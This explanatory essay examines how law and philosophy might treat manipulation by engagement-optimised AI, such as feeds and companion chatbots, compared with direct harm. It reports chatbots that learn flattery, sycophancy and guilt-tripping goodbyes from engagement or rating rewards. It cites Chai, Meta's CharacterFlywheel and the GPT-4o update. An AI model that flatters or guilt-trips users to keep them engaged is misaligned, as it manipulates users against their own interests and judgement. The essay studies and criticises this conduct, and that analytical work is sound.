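# How the law treats covert manipulation by engagement-optimised AI, compared with direct harm

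## What is being compared?

Engagement optimisation means training, tuning or designing a system so that people use it longer, more often or more intensely. Social media companies do it when they rank posts in a feed, and chatbot makers do it when they adjust how their chatbots talk. It matters especially for companion apps, whose whole product is conversation with a chatbot that plays a friend, mentor or partner.

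Optimising a feed for engagement often just makes it a better product, because people stay when it shows them things they like. But a system adjusted to hold attention can also come to influence users covertly, meaning in a way whose existence, method or purpose they do not notice. Some of that influence may be manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons.

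Direct harm is injury, illness or loss that a product or act causes, whether or not it subverted anyone's judgement. Lawyers have much more experience with it than with covert manipulation. A faulty heater that burns down a house causes direct harm without manipulating anyone. A salesman who exploits a customer's grief to sell a policy that turns out to be good value manipulates the customer but apparently causes them no loss. Engagement-optimised AI can do either, and sometimes both, so it helps to understand how a system acquires its tactics before asking what the law should do about them.

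### From a measured signal to a tactic

Feeds are the older kind of engagement-optimised AI. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines a recommender system as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which ones to show a user, as on the YouTube homepage. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), platforms rank items mainly by the predicted probability that the user will click on them, reply to them or share them. Platforms rank this way because they find that people with engagement-ranked feeds spend more time on the platform than people with chronological feeds, and are substantially more likely to still be using it in the long run.

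Clicks are a crude signal, so engineers look for better ones. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes training a model to predict users' later activity from what they did on one day, then keeping the signals that best predict whether they stay. Saving items and exploring varied content in depth were good predictors, while a large volume of shallow browsing was often a misleading signal. Users also came back sooner after longer sessions. The median time to return was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones, though this correlation does not show that longer sessions cause users to return sooner.

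Writers in Lawfare, several of whom work on Instagram's policies, object that recommenders use survey answers, freshness and relevance as well as engagement, and that a company that wants its platform to last must think about more than engagement. They have an interest in saying so, but their point about inputs is fair. It weakens the mechanism without removing it, because raising the engagement component still raises the mixed score.

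A chatbot has no stock of items to rank, so the adjustment falls on the replies themselves. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an unusually plain account of how this can work. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from 50 million partial conversations and labelled the chatbot's replies automatically. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. A second model, known as a reward model, learned from these labels to predict whether a new reply would get an answer. From then on, each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted several replies and the app sent the one with the best score:

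$$\text{reply sent} = \mathrm{argmax}_{r \in S}\; P(\text{user writes back} \mid r, \text{conversation so far})$$

Here $S$ is the set of drafts. The company tested the method in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old version or the new one. The average conversation became up to 70% longer, and retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30%.

That formula has no term for guilt, flattery, romance or the user's welfare. Suppose a user types that it is time for bed, and the chatbot drafts four replies. Three wish the user good night, and the fourth expresses hurt that the user is leaving already. If past users wrote back more often to replies that expressed hurt, the fourth gets the highest score and the app sends it. Nobody at the company needs to have written a rule about goodbyes for this to happen.

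In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss how a system may learn to manipulate people without its designers intending it. Their example from feeds is a recommender that nudges people into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it. They also caution that a system with an incentive to influence people may not act on it, because its data or training may be too limited. For lawyers, this means that a company's choice of signal is evidence of what its system might do, but someone still has to examine what it does.

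Emotionally charged tactics could plausibly score high. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. This may be because people who are already absorbed are the ones who start flirting. That would make little difference to a reward model like Chai's, which learns from correlations in logs and cannot by itself distinguish a cause from a coincidence.

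*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, judging success by how regularly people used them and how much they used them each time. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch beat the one before, the best by 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second. Meta trained the chatbots mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, because raw user behaviour was an unreliable signal. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups came to favour flattery, which Meta's engineers had not planned.

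The same team had more trouble with emojis. Emoji use rose sharply around the eleventh and twelfth versions, and the engineers reduced it after the emoji count and a drop in engagement had both exposed the problem. In a separate experiment, they hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. The chatbot's average count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns. A tactic that raises engagement would be missing one of the signs that exposed the emoji problem, because it would not cause a drop in engagement.

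OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious episode. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably contributed to this behaviour. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, so the company launched it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

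Ratings measure approval rather than use, so that episode is a borderline case of engagement optimisation. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It is hard to deny that a return rate is a target once a company uses it to decide which version to release, but merely monitoring the rate does not make it one.

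### Some legal vocabulary

A complaint about such a system can lead to a private lawsuit or to regulatory enforcement. In a private lawsuit, the person who claims to have suffered (the plaintiff) sues the company (the defendant). In regulatory enforcement, a public agency acts against the company.

Most private lawsuits over injuries fall under tort law, the rules on remedying harm from wrongful or injurious acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes American tort law, which is largely state law. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must ordinarily show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury which courts recognise. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could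 reasonably have anticipated the injury.

Under strict liability, someone injured by a defective product can recover damages from its commercial seller even if the seller was careful, but must still prove the defect, the injury and the causal link. Other torts require intent. Intentional infliction of emotional distress, for instance, requires extreme and outrageous conduct meant to cause severe mental anguish, so it is a poor fit for a tactic that nobody chose.

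A plaintiff who wins usually receives compensatory damages, money meant to make up for losses, including ones that are hard to price, such as pain and suffering. In exceptional cases where the defendant behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages, which serve only to punish.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can seek injunctions, which are court orders to stop, as well as restitution for consumers and, in some cases, civil penalties. Private litigants, including consumers, cannot enforce the FTC Act themselves (*Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*). The FTC can also investigate before it sues, and its consumer protection staff obtain evidence through civil investigative demands instead of subpoenas (FTC, 2025). This power is important in cases about engagement optimisation because the reward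 signals and test results are in the company's files, and the user sees only the conversation.

These terms reflect a difference between banning conduct and imposing liability for results. The Congressional Research Service illustrates negligence with a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal collision. Without the collision, there would be no negligence claim, however reckless the driving was. But a driver breaks a traffic rule against using a phone at the wheel just by picking one up, and a police officer can issue a fine even if the road is empty.

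The two categories partly overlap. Negligence requires bad conduct as well as a bad result, and punitive damages depend on how bad the conduct was. Legislators can also limit a ban to cases where the practice causes harm or is likely to, as the EU did for manipulation in its AI Act.

### Four invented cases

The following invented cases involve a companion app whose maker tuned it to keep conversations going. No employee chose the tactic used in the first three cases.

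- **Case 1.** The app has learned to answer goodbyes with guilt: it will be lonely, and the user always leaves so soon. An adult user stays ten minutes longer each day and suffers no injury.
- **Case 2.** The same tactic leads the user to buy a subscription.
- **Case 3.** After months of the same tactic, the user withdraws from friends, and a doctor diagnoses depression.
- **Case 4.** The user asks how much of a medicine to take. The app openly states a wrong dose, and the dose poisons the user.

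The conduct is the same in Cases 1 to 3, including the training, the messages and the reason the messages work. The user reads the guilt-inducing messages but does not see that the app sends them because they kept earlier users from leaving. (Definitions of manipulation differ on whether a guilt trip counts.) The cases differ only in what happens next, and much of that depends on the user's savings, friends and health, none of which the company controls. A company with a million users could face all three outcomes at once from a single model.

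In case 1, it is hard to say what a court would compensate. Ten minutes a day adds up to about sixty hours a year, but the user may have enjoyed some of them, and lost time is very different from the personal injury or property damage that negligence suits usually concern.

In Case 2, the user also pays money. But they get a subscription in return, and American courts are generally less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses.

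Depression, in case 3, is plainly an illness, so the difficulty is proving causation. The depression came after months of the tactic, but the case leaves open whether the tactic caused it, and a real plaintiff would start from the same position. People who are becoming depressed may withdraw from friends and talk to an app more as a result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, note research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier AI use, and they find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition. The lack of clear evidence across the research does not rule out causation in one person's case, but it makes causation harder for the plaintiff to prove.

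Case 4 involves injury without manipulation. The app made a plain false statement, which the user could have checked against the packet. This misinformed the user's judgement but did not bypass it. Engagement optimisation played no part, and the causal chain is short. If a court accepts that the app is a product, the claim looks much like one over a mislabelled bottle.

The law could sort these cases by result, by conduct or by both. Sorting by result groups cases 3 and 4 as injuries and leaves out case 1, so the company has little legal reason to abandon the tactic until someone falls ill and can prove why. Sorting by conduct groups cases 1 to 3 and lets the law address the tactic before anyone is injured. But it also penalises a company when nobody is worse off in any way a court could measure, and case 4 would need its own rule. It also requires a definition that distinguishes making users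 feel guilty from ordinary warmth, since a chatbot that says it enjoyed the conversation may also keep people talking. Using both means deciding whether the manipulation in case 3 makes the wrong more serious, or whether the depression would matter just as much if an honest but badly designed app had caused it.

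## What makes influence manipulative?

Philosophers have not agreed on a test that separates manipulation from other kinds of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, opens with ten everyday tactics, including charm, nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. Most people would call most of them manipulative, but some work by trickery and others by pressure, and it is hard to say what the two have in common.

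### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, imagine a car dealership whose manager wants the sales team to work later in summer. She might argue that shoppers stay out longer on light evenings, so the staff would earn more commission, or offer overtime pay. Either way she is persuading them, because she openly gives them a reason and leaves the decision to them. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home on time, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. They still understand why they are staying. If she makes the same threat but has no power to sack anyone, she is deceiving them by making them believe something false.

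Susser and colleagues treat deception as one form of manipulation. So do Carroll and colleagues, who add that a person can also manipulate someone by saying only true things. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from flying can mention several real, recent plane crashes.

A nudge steers people in a predictable direction by changing how choices are arranged or presented, without removing options or significantly changing what they cost. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide, and a nutrition label does neither. They also describe Uber messages telling drivers who tried to log off that they were, for instance, $10 short of making $330. Even if the figure is right, the target is arbitrary, and the message plays on people's preoccupation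 with goals. Whether the message is manipulative under this test depends on whether drivers can see its purpose.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. The influence may act on beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour. It is hidden if the person is not conscious of it, or if it undermines the assumptions they would normally rely on to notice it. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and targeting a particular person's weaknesses makes the manipulation worse, but the definition requires only that the influence be hidden.

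They illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are not manipulating them, because the temptation is open. Friends who secretly arrange for the person to see articles about alcohol and weight gain are manipulating them, even though the person makes a better decision as a result.

The open guilt trip is the standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* uses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terribly guilty and cancels. Her father hides nothing, and Janice may know exactly what he is doing, yet it seems a clear case of manipulation.

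Susser and colleagues reply that Janice was not manipulated. Either she could not resist, in which case her father coerced her, or she could have resisted and simply acted on a bad reason. This keeps the definition tidy, but it excludes getting someone to act on a bad reason by making them feel guilty, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by manipulation.

Klenk also objects that, if manipulation has to be hidden, an act stops being manipulative as soon as the target sees through it. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what their colleagues will think. It would be strange if the buyer's alertness determined whether he acted manipulatively. Klenk adds that this view encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues partly answer the first objection by distinguishing manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative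 practices, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's appeal can be a manipulative practice even if it fails. But this distinction does not resolve the case of Janice, whose father's tactic was both open and successful.

It is also unclear what has to be hidden. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets work partly through psychological mechanisms that few smokers could describe. Susser and colleagues do not think this makes the pictures manipulative, because smokers can easily guess who put them there and why. It would be different if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping that people would drink instead of smoking.

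The companion app in Case 1 falls somewhere in between. The user can read the message about loneliness, but would normally assume that anyone who claims to be lonely says so because they feel that way. So the message's purpose is hidden. However, Susser and colleagues also require that someone intend it to be hidden, and nobody did in Case 1.

### Getting round a person's reason

Another approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers very little. The clearest example would be a subliminal message, strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak to notice. According to *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023), such effects tend to leave no trace after a tenth of a second, and seem to trigger actions only in people who already intended to perform them. None of the encyclopedia's ten tactics bypasses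 reason as completely as a subliminal message would.

A looser definition, which counts any influence that works by something other than reasons, covers too much. Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), asks about a city that requires utilities to supply clean energy by default, while letting customers opt out to save money. Suppose the city writes to every household to explain that it set this default because most people never change it. Many households still won't change it, since a nudge can keep working on people who know about it, as Bermúdez and colleagues point out. Inertia would then explain much of the default's effect, but every household would know this and could easily opt out. It would be odd to call that manipulation, which suggests that bypassing reason is not enough to make influence manipulative.

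But disclosure does not always determine whether influence is manipulative. Klenk describes Zaire, an online marketer who has no plans for children and starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision. Klenk thinks the advertisements manipulate her. The difference may be that the energy customer can act on what they know by switching, while Zaire's doubt persists despite what she knows. Likewise, users of a companion app might feel just as guilty even if the app labelled its goodbyes as messages chosen to keep them talking.

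Other philosophers think manipulation misuses reason instead of bypassing it. Massimo Renzo, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a manipulator intentionally exploits a person's capacity to act on reasons so that they respond to those reasons badly. This fits guilt trips well, because they work on people who care about others. But it leaves open which reasons matter. Janice has a selfish reason to take her trip and perhaps a moral reason to spare her parents the worry, and whether she responded badly depends on how one weighs them.

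Sunstein's best-known definition, from 2016, is similar. It counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The influence need not be hidden or intentional, so an open guilt trip can count. The word "sufficiently" causes a problem. Sunstein allows that manipulating a kidnapper might be justified to save the victim. Susser and colleagues object that, if so, the rescuers presumably appealed to the kidnapper's deliberation as much as they should have, so by this definition they did not manipulate anyone.

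In the 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that any single definition of manipulation will cover every case, and offers two different accounts. The book opens with test cases, including a parent's guilt trip and an AI feed that learns to maximise engagement until some users seem addicted. Sunstein wants to define manipulation before judging it, since a doctor might manipulate a patient for the patient's own good. The book also proposes a legal right against manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is enough for this purpose, as long as it picks out the kinds of manipulation that governments should regulate. This seems right, because a legislature can leave the parent alone without deciding whether the guilt trip was manipulative.

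### Faulty emotions and indifferent influence

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for each. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant. An open guilt trip can therefore be manipulative, because it may make the target feel far guiltier than the situation deserves.

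Whether influence is manipulative can depend on who judges what the situation deserves. On Noggle's original account, a manipulator must aim at a state that he himself regards as faulty. In Barnhill's story, Janice's father thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty, so he is not manipulating her on that account, though he is if it is enough that her guilt is in fact excessive. The choice between these standards matters even more for a chatbot, which may have no view about how guilty its users should feel.

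Noggle's approach explains nagging and emotional blackmail less well. A parent who finally buys a phone for a nagging teenager may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In 2025 Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, revised the theory to say that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which includes giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. Critics doubt that all manipulative pressure works through this kind of weakness of will.

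For Klenk, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to them any reasons they have for doing so. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, therefore counts a politician as a manipulator if they give voters sound arguments only because sound arguments happen to win votes. This is surprising, since the voters get good reasons and can judge them for themselves. It follows from defining manipulation by how the influencer chooses a method, regardless of what the method does to the audience.

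### Can a system manipulate if nobody meant it to?

Most of these definitions assume that a manipulator has intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an engagement-maximising algorithm that comes to use tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could conclude that manipulation does not require intent, or that it does and so the algorithm does not manipulate anyone. Some philosophers compromise by calling such influence "manipulation-like".

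Even between people, manipulation can involve little intent. The encyclopedia describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty, though she never consciously means to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for someone to aim at getting what they want while being reckless about how they get it. A company that tunes its chatbot to get replies, and never looks at how the chatbot gets them, is acting in a similar way.

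Carroll and colleagues characterise AI manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, with arrows leading from the system's decisions, through whatever they affect, to its reward. If a path runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to influence that state. In Case 1, the path might look like this:

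$$\text{message} \rightarrow \text{user feels guilty} \rightarrow \text{user writes back} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

The time span of the reward matters too. A system rewarded only for the next reply has an incentive to make the user feel guilty now, but not to make them dependent over six months. The company can add that longer-term incentive without noticing. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeatedly retraining and adjusting a system can favour long-term manipulative tactics, even if each version optimises only a short-term measure. This could happen at a company that keeps whichever version retains the most users.

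On one definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not imply that the system has a mind. A test that Henry Ashton based on criminal law has four conditions: the system has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Chai's companion app comes close to meeting all four. It chooses among several drafts, logs whether the user replied, and is optimised for replies. It also predicts replies, which is at least close to foreseeing them. But it does not predict guilt, so on this test it might intend to keep the user talking without intending to make them feel guilty.

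Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it, because people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Like the hidden-influence view, this requirement has trouble accounting for open guilt trips. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

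Assessing harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The user in Case 1 spends ten more minutes a day on the app. We could compare this with using an app that says good night, a rival's app or no app at all. Each baseline may give a different answer, and choosing between them involves judging how people ought to spend their evenings.

Of these four features, a training incentive is the most promising substitute for human intent. Intent is useful in a definition because it rules out accidents. Suppose a chatbot trying out random replies happens to produce a guilt-inducing one. Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition without intent might count this as manipulation. Klenk suggests looking at function instead. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designers intended, because that effect explains why it is designed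 that way. Similarly, the app in Case 1 sends guilt trips because they kept earlier users talking. If the company retrained it on users who leave as soon as a chatbot guilt-trips them, the guilt trips should disappear. The random reply has no such explanation, so it still counts as an accident.

If an incentive to influence people were enough to make a product manipulative, nearly every successful product would be manipulative, because products sell through their effect on people. A bakery keeps making the loaves that customers come back for. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn, which has an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless without that incentive.

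Klenk accepts much of this. Sellers often do not aim to reveal reasons to buyers, so much selling is manipulative on Klenk's definition, but Klenk does not think manipulation is always wrong. This position is consistent, but it makes the definition hard to use in a ban, because lawmakers would need another test to identify which manipulation to ban. Klenk still considers avoiding classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative to be a key challenge.

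A better reply is to replace only the intent condition with the incentive and keep the other conditions. On a version of Noggle's view, a system would manipulate people if it used a tactic because the tactic works, and the tactic worked by giving them faulty beliefs or emotions. The bakery and the maths software would then not count as manipulative, because customers come back for good bread and students come to believe things that are true. The guilt trip in Case 1 would still count, assuming that the app does not feel lonely.

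Consent helps with some of the remaining cases, such as a student who asks for software that will get them to do more maths. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would want to spend on a platform next month, and having the system take the answer into account. They also note that companies have a conflict of interest, since some users would say they want to spend less time.

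The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the possibility of calling a system manipulative when its designers did not take enough care to prevent manipulation. Under this standard, a company that looked for guilt trips and removed them would not be blamed for occasionally missing one. This resembles negligence without the requirement of injury, and courts are used to judging whether a company was careful enough.

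### Is Case 1 manipulation?

| Definition | Verdict on Case 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | The purpose is hidden, but nobody intended to hide it |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | The user reads the messages and thinks about them |
| Misusing reason (Renzo) | No, as worded | Nobody intended to exploit the user's concern for others |
| Faulty beliefs or emotions (Noggle) | No, as worded | The guilt is misplaced, but nobody was trying to cause it |
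| Too little appeal to deliberation (Sunstein, 2016) | Probably | The messages work mainly through guilt, and the definition does not mention intent |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | The app picks messages that get replies, whether or not they reveal reasons |

Three of the four negative verdicts depend on intent. If function can replace intent, Renzo's and Noggle's definitions would count Case 1 as manipulation, and Susser and colleagues' definition might too, if the tactic works partly because users do not know its purpose. This is why the EU AI Act's reference to "purposefully manipulative" techniques matters.

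The guilt trip is most clearly manipulative under Klenk's definition, but that definition also covers a chatbot saying it enjoyed the conversation, if the app chose that line in the same way. Noggle's definition, with function in place of intent, distinguishes the two better. Under it, the guilt trip is manipulative because the guilt is misplaced, while the friendly goodbye is not manipulative unless it misleads the user about what the chatbot feels.

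## Is manipulation wrong when nobody is hurt?

Even if the guilt trip in Case 1 counts as manipulation, the user only stays ten minutes longer each day and suffers no injury. Someone who thinks the app's maker has wronged this user could say that manipulation is itself a kind of harm, or that people can wrong someone without harming them. Which answer is more convincing depends on what harm is.

### Two accounts of harm

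On the simplest account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Edwards illustrates a problem with this account in *Harm Principles* (2014), using an example of two malicious doctors. Doctor A gives a patient a drug that prolongs a fever. If Doctor A had done nothing, Doctor B would have poisoned the patient, which would have been worse. The account therefore implies that Doctor A did not harm the patient, which is hard to believe.

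Companion apps raise the same problem. If the baseline for Case 1 is a rival app that uses the same guilt trips, a company could defend a bad practice by showing that all its competitors do the same.

One solution is to compare a person's situation with the one they are morally entitled to be in. The patient was entitled to be neither feverish nor poisoned, so whichever doctor acts does harm. But then we have to work out what people are entitled to before we can say whether they were harmed, so harm is no longer independent evidence that someone did wrong.

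The philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things in which they have a stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains that he also required the setback to result from wrongful conduct, since otherwise professional tennis players would harm every opponent they beat. Mere distress or irritation does not set back an interest in Feinberg's sense, but a trespass that a landowner never notices does, even though it changes nothing in the owner's life.

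In Case 1, the simple comparison depends on what the user would have done with the ten minutes, while Feinberg's account depends on which interests the user has. Most people would accept that the user has an interest in sleeping or seeing friends. Whether they also have an interest in making up their own mind is much more controversial. If they do, manipulation would set that interest back however they spend the evening.

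### Wronging without harming

Arthur Ripstein argues in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) that harm cannot explain a familiar class of wrongs. In his best-known example, a man enters someone's home without permission, naps in the bed and leaves. Nobody ever finds out, and the nap has no discernible effects. Most people would still say that he wronged the owner.

Ripstein's explanation is that each person is sovereign over a sphere of their own, in which they answer only to themselves. Gardner's *Ripstein on Private Authority* discusses a later version of this view, on which what owners say about their bodies and property is binding simply because they say it. The man needed permission and did not have it, so leaving the sheets clean makes no difference. Similarly, the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar say it would be wrong to cut off some of a sleeping person's hair without consent,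 even if this helped others and the person never knew.

Feinberg could reply that the nap does harm the owner, because it sets back the owner's interest in deciding who comes in. That would preserve the link between wrong and harm, but only by counting the owner's right as one of the owner's interests.

### The argument for a ban

If people can wrong each other without doing harm, there is a fairly simple argument for prohibiting manipulation as such:

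1. Tactics like the guilt trip in Case 1 subvert a person's judgement.
2. People have a claim against others not to subvert their judgement.
3. That claim does not depend on how things turn out.
4. The law may enforce claims of this kind.

So the law may prohibit manipulation even when it hurts nobody. But it should do so only if the ban would not do more damage than the manipulation.

### Does the tactic subvert anyone's judgement?

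Benn and Lazar write about "automated influence", the use of AI to collect data about people and target them with attempts to change their behaviour. They think influence is manipulative if it changes a person's behaviour by undermining that person's ability to choose in ways that advance their own goals, even if it is not hidden.

But Benn and Lazar doubt that this is the main thing wrong with automated influence. Most online advertising works by choosing which product to show to whom, which marketers have always done. Platforms may be addictive, but so are video games. Advertising is also unlikely to change any one person's behaviour, and people seem harder to sway when more is at stake. Benn and Lazar consider manipulation more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads to a much worse choice, so they would presumably consider Case 1 minor.

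But the argument above only requires that manipulation is wrong, even if the wrong is minor. The evidence for weak effects also comes mostly from advertisements, which people can scroll past. It doesn't show whether a companion that someone confides in every night has more influence.

### Do people have a claim against it?

Manipulation sometimes benefits the person manipulated. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein mentions people who manipulate a spouse to protect the spouse's health. He also describes how his mother told her husband that hospital tests had found nothing serious, when he had a brain tumour and about a year to live. Sunstein does not know whether she was wrong to lie.

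These cases show that a claim against manipulation can be outweighed, but not that it doesn't exist. Someone who enters a house without permission is trespassing even if they do something helpful while they're there. The sympathetic cases also involve someone who knows the other person well and is trying to help them, neither of which is true of an app that sends whichever message is most likely to get a reply.

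A more difficult problem is that people can talk to me without entering my house, but not without affecting what I think. If I had the same control over my judgement as over my bed, ordinary conversation would be a kind of trespass. So I can have a claim only against certain kinds of influence, and philosophers disagree about which ones.

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (abstract on Soziopolis), Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation violates our rights against other people's interference, and that these are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. On this view, the user in Case 1 would not need to show that they had become less autonomous, but they would have to say which right the guilt trip violated. If the app falsely says it will be lonely, a right against deception is a plausible candidate. A violated right is much harder to find if the app merely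 says, truthfully, that the user has left early every night this week.

### Does the claim depend on results?

Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that manipulation, like lying, deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, whatever happens afterwards. The welfarist reason concerns how well people's lives go. Manipulators replace a person's own choices with those of outsiders, who probably know less about that person's life. This second reason seems to depend on results, so a welfarist apparently has no objection if an outsider happens to choose well.

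A welfarist could draw a reply from Gardner's discussion of property. Gardner thinks we can defend owners' wide authority, even though they can leave good houses empty or ruin their farmland by overworking it, because a system of property rights leads to better use of things overall than the alternatives do. A welfarist could likewise say that lives go better overall if people respect each other's judgement, and so object even to a manipulation that turned out well. The objection would still rest on results, but on those of the general rule rather than of each case.

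The welfarist reason is particularly strong against engagement optimisation. A doctor who manipulates a patient may be mistaken about what is good for the patient, but a system like Chai's does not estimate what is good for the user at all, so a guilt trip that benefits some users does so only by luck.

Benn and Lazar suggest that the seriousness of the wrong depends on how likely the manipulation was to succeed. Suppose someone tries a long shot on 25 people and it works on one of them. If that person had as serious a complaint as the victim of a tactic that was almost certain to work, the other 24, who were unaffected, would have almost as serious a complaint too, because a long shot that fails is not much less wrong than one that succeeds. That is implausible, so Benn and Lazar conclude that a successful long shot can be much less wrong than a success that was almost certain.

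This seems right about a single message, but a companion app gets another chance every night. Suppose a guilt trip has a one in twenty chance of delaying any particular goodbye. If each attempt is independent, the chance that it works at least once in 100 goodbyes is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

An app that is unlikely to manipulate a user tonight can therefore be almost certain to do so within a few months.

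### May the law enforce it?

John Stuart Mill's harm principle is the best-known objection to enforcing such a claim. It holds that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Mill would not object in principle to a law aimed at Case 3, where the user becomes depressed, if the app caused the depression. But the wrongness of manipulation would not by itself justify a law against Case 1.

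Ripstein responds by abandoning the harm principle and letting the state protect each person's sovereignty instead. In *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, Tadros (2011) argues that neither principle is sufficient. Sovereignty explains some cases that harm cannot, but it is a poor basis for protecting people who lack the capacity to govern themselves. That is a serious weakness if sovereignty is the basis for a law about manipulation, because young children have little of that capacity and may be very easy to manipulate. Tadros concludes that a valid principle must draw on both ideas.

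Edwards defends a version of the harm principle that allows the law to ban even a harmless nap in someone else's home. On this version, the law may ban a type of act if the ban would prevent harm, even if some of the acts it covers are harmless. If only harmful trespass were a crime, rather than all trespass, more people would probably enter other people's homes, and some would find that the owner was in after all. Some owners would spend more on security, and others would feel less able to enjoy their homes. So banning all trespass probably prevents harm.

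The same reasoning applies to the companion app. The tactic is the same in Case 1 and Case 3, so a ban on using guilt when users say goodbye could prevent illness by covering both cases. This reply still needs evidence that the tactic sometimes causes illness or some other harm, but the evidence can be about users in general.

A specific ban may also be easier to follow. Edwards points out that bad drivers who think they are experts may ignore a rule against dangerous driving, but can see that 50 miles per hour is over a limit of 30. Similarly, a company may believe that its chatbot is affectionate rather than manipulative, but it can check how the chatbot responds when users say goodbye.

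Ripstein and the legal philosopher Antony Duff object that this gives the wrong reason for the ban. We punish the napper at least partly because he wronged the owner, not just to discourage more dangerous trespassers. Someone who thinks the user in Case 1 has a complaint of their own will have the same objection to a ban that exists to protect other users. For a legislature, though, the reason may not matter much. It can ban a manipulative tactic to prevent harm, as Mill would require, without requiring proof of harm in each case.

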